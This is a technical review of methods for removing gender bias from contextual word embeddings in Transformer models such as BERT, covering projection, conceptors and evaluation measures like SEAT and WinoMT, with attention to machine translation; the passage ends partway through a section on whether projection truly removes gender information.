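# Removing gender bias from contextual word embeddings: projection, fine-tuning and the cost for machine translation

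## What does it mean for a contextual word embedding to be gender-biased?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word inside a language-processing system. Systems learn these vectors from large collections of text, and words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors. These texts mention men more often than women, and "nurse" tends to appear near "she" and "engineer" near "he". The vectors reflect these patterns as well as the words' meanings. When the vector for "nurse" is closer to those of words for women than to those of words for men, although nothing in the meaning of "nurse" requires it, researchers call this gender bias, and they call its removal debiasing.

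Debiasing is awkward in machine translation because a system that has lost all information about gender cannot translate "she is a doctor" into German, which has different words for female and male doctors. Debiasing also requires collecting data and running computers for longer. It may lower general translation quality, and it still doesn't cover some cases, such as people who are neither women nor men.

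### One word, many vectors

Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe produced static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. "Bank" had one vector whether it meant the side of a river or a place to keep money. A contextual embedding is the vector a model computes for a word in a particular sentence, and it changes when the sentence changes.

Most models that compute such vectors are Transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation. Layer 0 of a Transformer is a lookup table with one vector per vocabulary item. Each layer above it recomputes every vector in the sentence, mixing in information from the other words through a mechanism called attention. In a model with 12 layers, "nurse" therefore has a different set of 12 contextual vectors in each sentence.

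In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared the vectors of the same word across sentences in three early contextual models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. The comparison used cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A word's vectors were less similar in higher layers. On average, even the best single substitute vector explained less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. What holds for "nurse" in one sentence therefore may not hold for it in another.

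Models do not always work with whole words. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) describes a common way to build a vocabulary, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into one symbol. Frequent words end up whole, while rare ones stay split into pieces called sub-word tokens. To get one vector for a split word, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, average the vectors of its pieces. The splitting can matter a good deal for gender. For example, a model may receive German "Ärztin" (female doctor) as a stem plus the ending "-in", so that a single token marks the person's gender.

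Researchers usually test debiasing methods on BERT, an encoder that takes in a whole sentence, uses the context on both sides of each word, and outputs vectors rather than text. The smaller version in *BERT* (2018) has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, and the larger has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector. Both use a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. A translation model is usually an encoder–decoder. Its encoder turns the English sentence into contextual vectors, and its decoder generates the translation one token at a time, based on those vectors and the tokens already generated.

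An early gender error can therefore lead to others. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) gave their English–German system the sentence "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty". The system translated "the developer" as the masculine "den Entwickler" and, some words later, "she" as "er" (he), although the English pronoun is clearly feminine.

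### Meaning, stereotype and grammar

Some gender information belongs in a word's vector. The word "she" refers to a woman or girl, and a vector for "she" without that information would be a bad one. The same is true of "father" and "woman". Words like these, whose meaning includes gender, are called attribute words.

The definition of "nurse" doesn't mention gender, but texts associate the word with women. Words that should be gender-neutral but carry a stereotype are called target words, and most of those in the research are names of occupations.

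Some languages also mark gender in their grammar. A German speaker who mentions a doctor has to choose between "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin", and the choice affects the article as well as the noun. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) point out in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* that grammatical gender is basically a way of sorting nouns into classes. Some languages have dozens of classes, and many assign them to inanimate objects too. For nouns that refer to people, though, the class mostly follows the person's gender, so a translation can get that person's gender wrong.

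English requires far fewer such choices. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, sort languages into three groups. Finnish and Turkish are genderless. They hardly mark gender outside a few words, such as those for "sister" and "brother", and Turkish uses one pronoun for both "he" and "she". English and Danish mark gender in pronouns and some nouns. Spanish and Arabic mark it throughout the sentence, on nouns, articles, adjectives and sometimes verbs, and German and Hebrew also have grammatical gender. In English, "he is a good friend" and "she is a good friend" differ only in the pronoun, but in Spanish the article, adjective and noun also change.

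English sometimes does not specify a person's gender. Daphne du Maurier never states the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, so translators into five languages with grammatical gender each had to make the cook a man or a woman. A machine translating "The doctor had been busy" into German has the same problem. In "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy", however, a human reader would normally take "she" to be the doctor, so "die Ärztin" is the right translation of "the doctor".

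This suggests a working definition in which a contextual embedding of a target word is biased when it leans towards one gender without support from the sentence, or against what the sentence establishes. A feminine lean for "nurse" is a stereotype in "The nurse was tired", but a masculine lean in "The nurse said he was tired" is correct information that a translation system needs. Kaneko and Bollegala set a stricter standard, that the vector of a target word should contain no gender information in any sentence. That may suit a program that sorts film reviews, but in the encoder of a translation system it could remove the link between "nurse" and "he" that the decoder relies on.

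### Why contextual vectors are harder to correct

Debiasing a static embedding means editing its table of word vectors. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a gender direction, the direction in vector space along which masculine and feminine words differ. Projection subtracts a vector's component along that direction, or along several directions (a gender subspace) when one is not enough. Once this has been done for every target word and the table saved, every program that loads the table gets the new vectors.

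A Transformer has such a table only at layer 0. The layers above compute contextual vectors using their own learned weights, which editing the table does not change. Kaneko and Bollegala note that the larger BERT has 340 million parameters related in complicated ways, so it is not obvious which of them produce a given word's bias. A word can also show bias in one sentence and not in another, so a correction fitted to one set of sentences may miss bias in others.

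Counterfactual augmentation adds a gender-swapped copy of each gendered sentence to the training data. For example, "The engineer finished her work" is added alongside "The engineer finished his work". Applying this to an existing model would mean retraining it from scratch on the enlarged data, which is possible but expensive. The swap is also hard to do well in translation data. As Saunders and Byrne explain, it has to change every word that refers to the same person, in both the English sentence and its translation, and a sentence may mention several people.

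Most work therefore starts from a model that has already been trained. Fine-tuning continues its training on a smaller, chosen dataset or with a new loss, the quantity that training minimises. If the new data are narrow, the model can lose general ability, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Concept erasure changes the representations so that a given class of classifiers, such as all linear ones, can no longer predict gender from them. For translation, the natural data for fine-tuning would be a gender-balanced parallel corpus, a set of sentences paired with their translations in which women and men are mentioned equally often, ideally in the same roles.

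### SEAT

Intrinsic bias is bias measured in the vectors themselves. Extrinsic bias is bias measured in what a system outputs on a task.

The standard intrinsic measure for contextual models is the Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, from May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*. It adapts an older test for single words, WEAT, by putting each word into a sentence with almost no content of its own, such as "This is Katie." The model turns each sentence into one vector. Take two sets of gendered sentences, X with men's names and Y with women's, and two sets of topic sentences, A about careers and B about family. For any sentence vector w, the score

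s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

is positive when w lies nearer to the career sentences and negative when it lies nearer to the family ones. The first average runs over all a in A, the second over all b in B. The effect size is then

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together.

A value near zero means the test found no difference between the names. A large positive value means men's names lie closer to career words. To see whether chance could explain the result, the test reshuffles the names into random halves many times and counts how often the shuffled score exceeds the real one.

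On this test, sentence vectors averaged from static GloVe embeddings scored 1.74 and the larger BERT scored 0.08. May and colleagues warn that SEAT can detect a bias but cannot show that there is none, so BERT's low score does not mean it is nearly free of the stereotype. The score covers only the words and sentence frames in the test. BERT's results were also inconsistent. A test linking men to mathematics and women to art gave a p-value of 0.00001, while a near-identical test with science in place of mathematics gave 0.14, which is not significant. Kaneko and Bollegala later reported 1.04 for the smaller BERT on the careers-and-family test, far from the larger model's 0.08. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) also found SEAT erratic on BERT.

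Cosine similarity may be part of the problem. Ethayarajh found that the contextual vectors of all words lie in a narrow cone, so that in the last layer of GPT-2 even two random words have a cosine close to 1. Differences between angles are therefore a crude measure in that layer.

### The inference test

In *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) further objected to measuring distances because later layers transform the vectors in ways that a simple distance does not capture, and because a contextual model has no single vector for "driver" to measure from. They instead looked for bias in a model's conclusions, using natural language inference. In this task, a classifier decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

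"The doctor bought a car" neither implies nor contradicts "The woman bought a car", because the doctor may or may not be a woman, so the right label is neutral. If the classifier labels the pair a contradiction, it has in effect treated the doctor as a man. Dev and colleagues filled one template with 164 occupations, 27 verbs, 184 objects and three pairs of gendered words, such as "man" and "woman", to make more than two million sentence pairs that should all be labelled neutral. Their main score is the average probability that the classifier assigns to "neutral", ideally 1. GloVe scored 0.387, ELMo 0.417 and BERT 0.421, so the contextual models were hardly better than the static one on this test.

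Matched sentence pairs that differ only in one gendered word are better evidence of gender bias than a low score alone, which could also come from a weak classifier that mislabels neutral pairs of every kind. With "The driver owns a cabinet" as the first sentence, a classifier built on GloVe gave entailment a probability of 0.497 when the second sentence was about a man. When the second sentence was about a woman, it gave contradiction a probability of 0.654.

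### WinoMT

The usual measure of gender bias in translation is WinoMT, introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) and assembled from two existing English test sets. Each of its 3,888 sentences names people by their roles and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", for example, "her" refers to the doctor, so the doctor is a woman. The person the pronoun refers to is male in 1,826 sentences, female in 1,822 and neutral in 240.

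Suppose a system translates this sentence into Spanish. A word-alignment program matches each English word with its Spanish counterpart and links "the doctor" to, for example, "el doctor". A grammatical analyser then identifies the gender of the Spanish words. "El" is a masculine article, so the translated doctor is a man. The doctor in the English sentence is a woman, so the translation should have been "la doctora" and counts as an error. This method needs no human reference translation, so one set of English sentences works for eight target languages.

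The procedure makes some mistakes. Without vowel marks, the Hebrew words for a male and a female baker look identical, and the Spanish "sastre" (tailor) has no feminine form. Native speakers checked samples from every system and language. They agreed with the automatic reading in 87% of cases on average, and with one another in 90%.

Three numbers come out of the test:

- Accuracy is the share of translations in which the person's occupation gets the gender that the English pronoun indicates.
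- ΔG is the F1 score for masculine cases minus the F1 score for feminine ones. F1 combines two things: how many of the women came out as women, and how many of the feminine translations really referred to women (and likewise for men).
- ΔS is the accuracy on stereotypical cases, such as male doctors and female nurses, minus the accuracy on anti-stereotypical ones, such as female doctors and male nurses. Stanovsky and colleagues computed it from F1 scores; Saunders and Byrne use accuracy.

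ΔG and ΔS should both be close to zero, but a ΔS of zero can be misleading. A system that makes everyone male gets about 50% of the stereotypical cases right (the male doctors but not the female nurses) and about 50% of the anti-stereotypical ones (the male nurses but not the female doctors). Its ΔS is therefore about zero, so it looks free of stereotypes even though it gets every woman's gender wrong. Its ΔG is large, because masculine F1 is about 67 and feminine F1 is 0 when the neutral sentences are left out.

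Something close to this happened with real systems in 2019:

| System and target language | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Translator, German | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Google Translate, Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0 | 49.4 | 5.3 |
| Imaginary all-male system | about 50 | about 67 | about 0 |

Of the systems that Stanovsky and colleagues tested, SYSTRAN's Arabic has the lowest ΔS but also the highest ΔG, while Microsoft's German has the best accuracy but a large ΔS. Ranking the systems by ΔS alone would put them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Saunders and Byrne therefore also report the ratio of masculine to feminine translations, which should be close to 1.

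When Stanovsky and colleagues put "handsome" before references to men and "pretty" before references to women, Google's accuracy in Spanish rose from 53.1% to 63.5%. The pronoun already established the gender in every sentence, so the improvement suggests that the systems were relying on stereotypes, since a stereotyped adjective helped where the grammar had not.

WinoMT measures only how well a system translates gender. For overall translation quality, researchers mostly use BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the word overlap between a machine translation and a human reference; the Transformer of Vaswani and colleagues scored 28.4 on English to German in 2017. WinoMT has no reference translations, so BLEU has to be computed on a separate, general test set. BLEU detects gender errors poorly. As Savoldi and colleagues observe, it treats all errors alike, and a general test set with the same surplus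 of men as the training data can even reward a biased guess. Debiasing studies therefore need both scores, but they should not rely too heavily on WinoMT, because its sentences are artificial and similar enough for a system to learn the pattern without getting better at ordinary text.

### Do the measures agree?

In much debiasing research, researchers have reported intrinsic scores in the hope that reducing bias in embeddings would also reduce it in applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether the two are related, using static embeddings in English and Spanish. They both increased and decreased the embeddings' bias, trained hundreds of models on the results, and compared WEAT scores with errors in working out whom a pronoun refers to and in detecting hate speech. The two kinds of score had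 a fairly strong positive correlation in a handful of conditions, but in most they had no correlation or a negative one.

Later work gives slightly more support to intrinsic measures. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows that their correlation with extrinsic measures can depend on the test data. One intrinsic measure correlated strongly with extrinsic ones on the same dataset, but hardly at all on a different dataset (r² = 0.025). *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews the field and still lists cases where an intrinsic score changes but the system's behaviour does not. The strongest support for intrinsic measures comes from *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), which repeats the comparison by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues using the same words in the intrinsic and extrinsic tests. WEAT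 scores then correlated moderately to strongly with bias in the pronoun task, but still hardly at all with bias in hate-speech detection. Even in the pronoun task, an embedding with a WEAT score of exactly zero left a gap of about 0.1 in F1.

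## How is a gender direction found and projected out of a Transformer?

If "she" and "he" differ mainly in gender, the difference between their vectors should point along the gender direction, and projecting that direction out of the vector for "nurse" should remove the word's feminine association. Researchers first tried this on static embeddings. In a Transformer, they also had to choose which layer to apply it to.

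### Finding the direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used a word2vec embedding of Google News articles that represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. They chose ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as she–he, mother–father and Mary–John, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair.

The ten difference vectors would ideally be parallel, but they differ in direction, partly because the words have other uses, as when people "man" a station or "grandfather" a regulation. Principal component analysis (PCA) extracts what the differences have in common by finding the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. For the ten gender differences, a single direction explained most of the variance, which does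 not happen with ten random vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues used this as the gender direction, though their method also works with the first few directions together.

### Subtracting it

Call the directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each scaled to length 1 and at right angles to the others. Projection replaces a vector h with

h′ = h − Σ⟨h, vᵢ⟩vᵢ

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the inner product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. It measures how far h extends along v. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *FairLangProc*, a Python package for debiasing language models, still use this formula, and note that the subspace usually has just one dimension.

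Take a vector with three numbers, h = (2, 1, 0.5), and a gender direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then

⟨h, v⟩ = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

h′ = (2, 1, 0.5) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 0.5).

The inner product of h′ and v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so h′ has no component along the gender direction.

Suppose h is the vector of "mother" and the vector of "father" is (−0.4, −2.2, 0.5), which differs from h only along v. Its inner product with v is −2, so projection also turns it into (0.8, −0.6, 0.5), and the two vectors become identical. Real vectors for "mother" and "father" differ in other ways too, but projection still removes much of what distinguishes them.

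Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore exempted words whose meaning includes gender. Using dictionary definitions, they picked 218 such words by hand from a vocabulary of about 26,000. They then trained a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that fits the best flat boundary between two groups of vectors, to find more among the embedding's three million entries. This gave 6,449 exempt words. The classifier's F1 score was only 0.63 in cross-validation, so the longer list must contain mistakes. Even the short list required judgement, because some words, such as "rabbi", are masculine in some Jewish congregations and neutral in others.

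A further step, called equalising, makes the two words of a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" identical except along the gender direction, so "babysit" is then equally close to both. But "grandfather" also loses its legal sense, which "grandmother" does not have.

To test the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the embedding to generate 150 analogies to "she is to he" and asked crowd workers to judge them. The share that most workers considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6% after debiasing. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the debiased one completed it with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed. The drop in stereotyped analogies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test looks for word pairs that differ along the she–he direction, which is nearly the direction that the method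 had just removed.

### At the input layer

The static method works unchanged on a Transformer's layer 0. Dev and colleagues settled on this layer after trying the others. They began with ELMo, which has three layers, the first essentially static. They averaged each word's vectors over a million sentences, found a clear gender direction in every layer, and projected it out of all three. On their inference test, the average probability of "neutral", the correct label, rose only from 0.417 to 0.423. Removing a random direction did slightly better, at 0.428. When they projected only the first layer and computed the other two from the result, the score rose to 0.488.

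In BERT, the gender direction is the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", both of which are single tokens, and it was projected out of the table of sub-token vectors. BERT needs fine-tuning before it can do the inference task, and the effect of the projection depended on when it was applied. Projecting only at test time, after fine-tuning, lowered the score from 0.421 to 0.396. Projecting during fine-tuning as well raised it to 0.516, still far from the ideal of 1, while accuracy on ordinary inference sentences stayed at 90.2%. A likely explanation is that a model fine-tuned on the original vectors comes to depend on the gender component and does worse when it is removed, whereas a model fine-tuned without it has to use other information.

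Dev and colleagues exempted no words, so their projection also affects "woman" and "father". *OSCAR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can weaken a correct inference in a classifier built on static GloVe vectors. Given "A matriarch sold a watch", the classifier assigned a 97% probability to the inference that a woman had sold a watch. After projection, the probability fell to 16%.

Their alternative, OSCAR, keeps the gender direction and removes only its overlap with a second direction, computed from occupation words. It rotates one of the two directions until they are at right angles, and rotates every other vector by an amount that depends on where it lies in the plane of the two directions. If the directions start 60 degrees apart, for example, OSCAR rotates one of them by 30 degrees and a vector halfway between them by 15. The part of each vector outside that plane stays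 the same.

On RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, OSCAR removed more of the stereotype than ordinary projection did. It raised the average probability of "neutral" from 34.9% to 56.6%, while projection raised it to 48.9%. For both methods, the researchers changed only the input table and then fine-tuned the whole model. They also tested whether the model still drew correct conclusions about gender, for example that a lady is a woman. With GloVe, the average probability of the correct answer on such pairs fell from 89.5% to 81.0% after projection and to 84.5% after OSCAR. With RoBERTa, it didn't fall under either method. The loss of meaning that motivated OSCAR is therefore mostly a problem of static embeddings, at least when fine-tuning follows.

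### At the sentence vector

Many applications, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, use a single vector for the whole sentence. In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) project gender out of that vector and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Their method, SENT-DEBIAS, needs pairs of sentences instead of pairs of words. To make the pairs, they took natural sentences containing a gendered word from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, dialogue from the television series *Friends* and spoken video reviews, and swapped the word for its counterpart. This worked better than templates such as "This is a ___". They skipped the equalising step because nobody can list all the sentences in which "man" and "woman" occur.

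PCA then has to find the gender direction among vectors that also differ in topic, style and length, so it matters what is subtracted beforehand. Subtracting the average of each sentence pair from its two members leaves only the difference between them, as in the method for words. The formula in the paper's text instead subtracts the average of all masculine sentences from each masculine one, and likewise for the feminine ones. Taken literally, this would remove the average gender difference before PCA could find it, leaving mostly differences in topic. The paper's pseudocode indexes the averages by pair, which would avoid the problem.

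On the careers-and-family version of SEAT, SENT-DEBIAS changed BERT's effect size from 0.477 to −0.096. For a copy of BERT fine-tuned on film reviews, the effect size went from 0.036 to −0.109, so a model with almost no measured bias ended up with slightly more, in the opposite direction. SENT-DEBIAS is of little use for translation, since a decoder works from the vectors of individual tokens.

### At every layer

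In 2020, Liang, Dufter and Schütze, in *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*, computed a separate gender direction for each layer of BERT and subtracted it from every token before passing the vectors on to the next layer. They found the directions with a method called DensRay. PCA ignores labels, so when someone applies it to a mixed list of gendered words, the main direction may reflect some other property. DensRay uses the labels. For a candidate direction q of length 1, it computes

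Σ ⟨q, a − b⟩² over pairs of different gender − Σ ⟨q, a − b⟩² over pairs of the same gender

with equal weight on the two sums, and picks the q with the highest value. Along that direction, masculine and feminine words lie far apart, while words of the same gender lie close together. The solution is an eigenvector of a matrix, so finding it requires no training. The researchers used 23 masculine and 23 feminine words, mostly for family members, and 5,000 occurrences of them in Wikipedia.

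For the test, they hid the first word of sentences such as "___ is a professor" and compared the probabilities that BERT assigned to "he" and "she" across 320 occupations. The bias score is the average difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. They also measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts ordinary text. These are the results for the smaller BERT:

| Method | he/she gap | Probability of "he" and "she" combined | Perplexity |
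|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 0.85 | 3.77 |
| First principal component of gendered words, all layers | 0.42 | 0.77 | 3.95 |
| Conceptor, last layer only | 0.68 | 0.28 | 4.46 |
| DensRay, all layers | 0.36 | 0.86 | 3.81 |

A gap of 1.98 means that the more likely pronoun was typically about seven times as probable as the other. After DensRay, it was 1.4 times as probable. For "professor", the probability of "he" fell from 0.84 to 0.53, and that of "she" rose from 0.13 to 0.37. The average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, barely changed (70.78 to 70.75), though for the larger BERT it fell from 75.8 to 74.9.

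The SEAT results are less convincing. On the test of whether a model associates men with mathematics and women with the arts, the larger BERT's score went from 0.38 to −0.73, a stronger association than before but in the opposite direction. The researchers counted this as a success because their significance test detects bias in only one direction.

Liang, Dufter and Schütze also applied directions computed from English words to multilingual BERT, a single model for many languages, and tested it in Chinese. Written Chinese has different characters for "he" and "she" but does not mark gender on occupations. With 302 translated sentences, the gap between the pronouns fell from 1.39 to 1.22, which means that one pronoun went from about four times as probable as the other to 3.4 times. This suggests that the two languages share part of a gender direction. The effect is small, but even in English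 the same procedure reduced the multilingual model's gap only from 1.66 to 1.33. The combined probability of the two pronouns in Chinese also fell from 0.31 to 0.17, so the model became worse at predicting that a pronoun belonged there.

### Conceptors

The conceptor in the table is a soft form of projection. Instead of deleting one direction, it shrinks many directions by different amounts. Given the vectors x of n gendered words, the conceptor C is the matrix that minimises

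(1/n) Σ‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²

where α is a setting that researchers usually leave at 1. The first term is small when C reproduces the gendered words well, and the second is small when C itself is small. C therefore keeps the directions along which these words have large components and drops the others. Debiasing multiplies each vector by I − C, which does the reverse. When α is 1 and the average squared component of the gendered words along one of C's main directions is s, debiasing multiplies a vector's component along that direction by 1/(1 + s). If s is 9, a tenth of the component remains. If s is 0.25, four fifths of it remains.

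An operation called OR merges the conceptors of several word lists, such as pronouns and first names. It can also merge a gender conceptor with a race conceptor.

*Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (2019) reports that conceptors work better than hard projection on word embeddings, but leaves the tuning for BERT to later research. Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022), in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, attribute the earlier trouble with BERT to a poor choice of gendered words. They removed outliers from the word lists, took the sentences from a cleaner corpus, and averaged the subword vectors of split words. Their conceptors reduced bias when applied to BERT's output, and the model kept its GLUE performance.

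They also built a version of BERT with a conceptor after every layer and continued its training so that the weights could adapt. This model could reduce bias more than the simpler method but was worse at predicting text. Liang, Dufter and Schütze had seen a more severe form of this problem. They used a conceptor only at the last layer because conceptors at every layer, without further training, made BERT's perplexity much worse.

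One reason may be that a conceptor works on the vectors of the gendered words, whereas the original method uses the differences between them. Ethayarajh found that the contextual vectors of all words point in roughly similar directions. Much of what "father" and "sister" share is therefore also shared by "table" and "run", and the conceptor shrinks that too.

### Why the direction can come back

After a projection at one layer, h′ has no component along that layer's gender direction, but the next layer computes new vectors from h′ with its own weights and has a different gender direction. In the worked example, h′ = (0.8, −0.6, 0.5) is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8, 0), but its third number is still 0.5. Suppose this number is higher for "nurse" and "librarian" than for "engineer" because it reflects something merely correlated with gender. If the next layer's weights map it onto that layer's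 gender direction, the new vectors will again have a gender component.

Attention can also carry gender information between words, so correcting only the occupation words would still allow information from "she" to reach "nurse" at the next layer.

Liang, Dufter and Schütze project every token at every layer, which removes some of the leftover gender information, but they compute all the directions in advance from the unmodified model. They note that debiasing one layer changes the gender direction at the next, so the stored directions become slightly inaccurate. Recomputing each direction after debiasing the layer below would be more accurate but slower. When they projected only one layer at a time, layers 7 to 10 of 12 had the largest effect. No single attention head, one of the parallel units that mix information between tokens in each layer, had a clear effect. Other methods deal with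 leftover gender information by finding and removing further directions one after another, as INLP does, or by penalising the gender component during training, as Kaneko and Bollegala do.

### Hard and soft projection at different depths

In *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) compared projection at several places inside BERT. They started at the final sentence vector and worked backwards, keeping the later projections each time they added an earlier one. They next projected the sentence token at the output of layer 12, then all tokens at the output of layer 11, and finally the three kinds of vectors that the attention mechanism of layer 11 uses in each of its 12 heads. They did not project ordinary tokens after layer 12, because their tasks use only the sentence token from that point on.

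In most of these places they tried both hard projection, which removes the whole gender component, and soft projection, which multiplies that component by the share of variance the direction explains before removing it. If v in the worked example explained 60% of the variance, soft projection would subtract 0.6 × 2 × v, giving (1.28, 0.04, 0.5). That vector's gender component is 0.8, down from 2.

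They measured intrinsic bias using BERT's judgment of whether one sentence can follow another. The score compares stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations, along with gender-swapped copies of each, and averages the 10% most biased cases. To measure extrinsic bias, they fine-tuned BERT on natural language inference and evaluated it on sentences from Dev and colleagues' test. Their fairness score multiplies the share of correct "neutral" answers by the share of occupations that got the same answer for men and women, so a perfect score is 1.

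| Earliest place of projection | Intrinsic bias (lower is better) | Fairness on inference (higher is better) | Accuracy on ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 0.04 | 88.9% |
| Sentence vector | 0.308 | 0.12 | 84.6% |
| Layer 12, sentence token | 0.288 | 0.14 | 86.8% |
| Layer 11, all tokens | 0.247 | 0.65 | 83.7% |
| Layer 11 and its attention | 0.194 | 0.41 | 84.8% |

Projecting the gender direction out of individual tokens at layer 11 greatly improved fairness. The share of correct answers rose from 38% to 80% and agreement between the sexes from 10% to 81%, while accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by about five points. Projecting the direction out of the sentence vector alone improved fairness little. A rerun of SENT-DEBIAS, which also acts on the sentence vector, left fairness at 0.04.

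Each row gives the best result among several settings, though, and the number of settings grows with depth, from two at the sentence vector to 32 at layer 11. Deeper projections may therefore do better partly because more settings were tried. The best settings also differed between the two kinds of bias, so the intrinsic score and the fairness score in a row mostly belong to different models. Across all 76 models, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.04, so a better intrinsic score gave no reason to expect fairer inferences.

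Soft projection mainly protected accuracy. In all 37 comparisons between models that differed only in how they treated the sentence vector, the soft version was more accurate on ordinary inference, by 5.8 points on average. Removing two directions completely tended to give worse intrinsic bias than removing one. Liang, Dufter and Schütze had also found that removing extra dimensions harmed BERT without reducing its bias further.

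These methods require few resources. Dawkins and colleagues need only a small set of sentence pairs, one pass through the model to compute the directions, and a few stored vectors. Most of the effort goes into testing settings on the target task.

### Does the gender direction follow the sentence?

All these methods treat the component along the gender direction as a stereotype and remove it. But if the vector for "plumber" in "She is a plumber" has a feminine component, removing it deletes correct information.

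In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words. They fitted an SVM to the last-layer vectors of gendered words such as "koning" (king) and "koningin" (queen), leaving out "zij", which means both "she" and "they". They took the direction perpendicular to the SVM's boundary as the gender direction. From about the 20th pass through the training data, the SVM classified the gender of words it had not seen with roughly 92% accuracy, so the direction captures gender in such words.

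They then put occupations into 5,148 short sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" (The woman is a plumber) and checked which side of the boundary the occupation's vector fell on. It matched the subject's gender in 82.5% of stereotypical sentences but in only 43.7% of anti-stereotypical ones, which is worse than guessing. The form of the occupation made a large difference when the subject was a woman:

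| Occupation, with a female subject | Unmarked form | Feminine ending |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically female | 60% | 97% |
| Stereotypically male | 9% | 83% |

In "The woman is a plumber", the vector for the unmarked "loodgieter" nearly always fell on the masculine side, even though the sentence makes the plumber's gender clear. With a male subject and a stereotypically female occupation, the match was also only 40%, so a preference for men does not fully explain the results.

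These results may not generalise, because the model learned from a small corpus and the study looked only at the last layer. Unmarked Dutch job titles are also historically masculine, so part of their lean comes from grammar. The direction comes from words with gender in their form or meaning, so this test would not detect the gender of a plumber in a particular sentence if a model represented it along another direction. The gender information in this model was spread across the 768 numbers in each vector. A classifier using only the best single number reached 77%, but leaving that number out of the full classifier made almost no difference.

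If larger models behave the same way, projecting this direction out of "loodgieter" would remove a masculine lean that is wrong in the sentence, and hardly any correct information with it. However, it would not add the feminine information that a system translating into German needs to choose "Klempnerin" over "Klempner".

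## Does projection really remove the gender information?

After projection, the vector for "nurse" has no component along the gender direction. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued that projection mostly hides the stereotype, because words that were biased toward the same gender before projection still lie close together.

Gonen and Goldberg tested two static embeddings that earlier researchers had debiased. One was the word2vec embedding of Bolukbasi and colleagues after projection. The other was GN-GloVe, a variant of GloVe whose training concentrates gender information in the last number of each vector, so that users can drop that number. Gonen and Goldberg excluded attribute words such as "mother" and "queen", then picked the 500 remaining words that had leaned most towards men in the original embedding and the 500 that had leaned most towards women. They sorted these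 words into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors by distance without using labels.

In another test, they used 1,000 words to train an SVM that can fit curved boundaries, then had it predict whether 4,000 other words had originally leaned towards men or women. For each occupation, they also counted how many of its nearest neighbours had originally leaned towards men, and correlated that count with the occupation's own original lean.

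| Test | word2vec | After projection | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters match the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts the lean of new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Occupation's lean and its neighbours' (correlation) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

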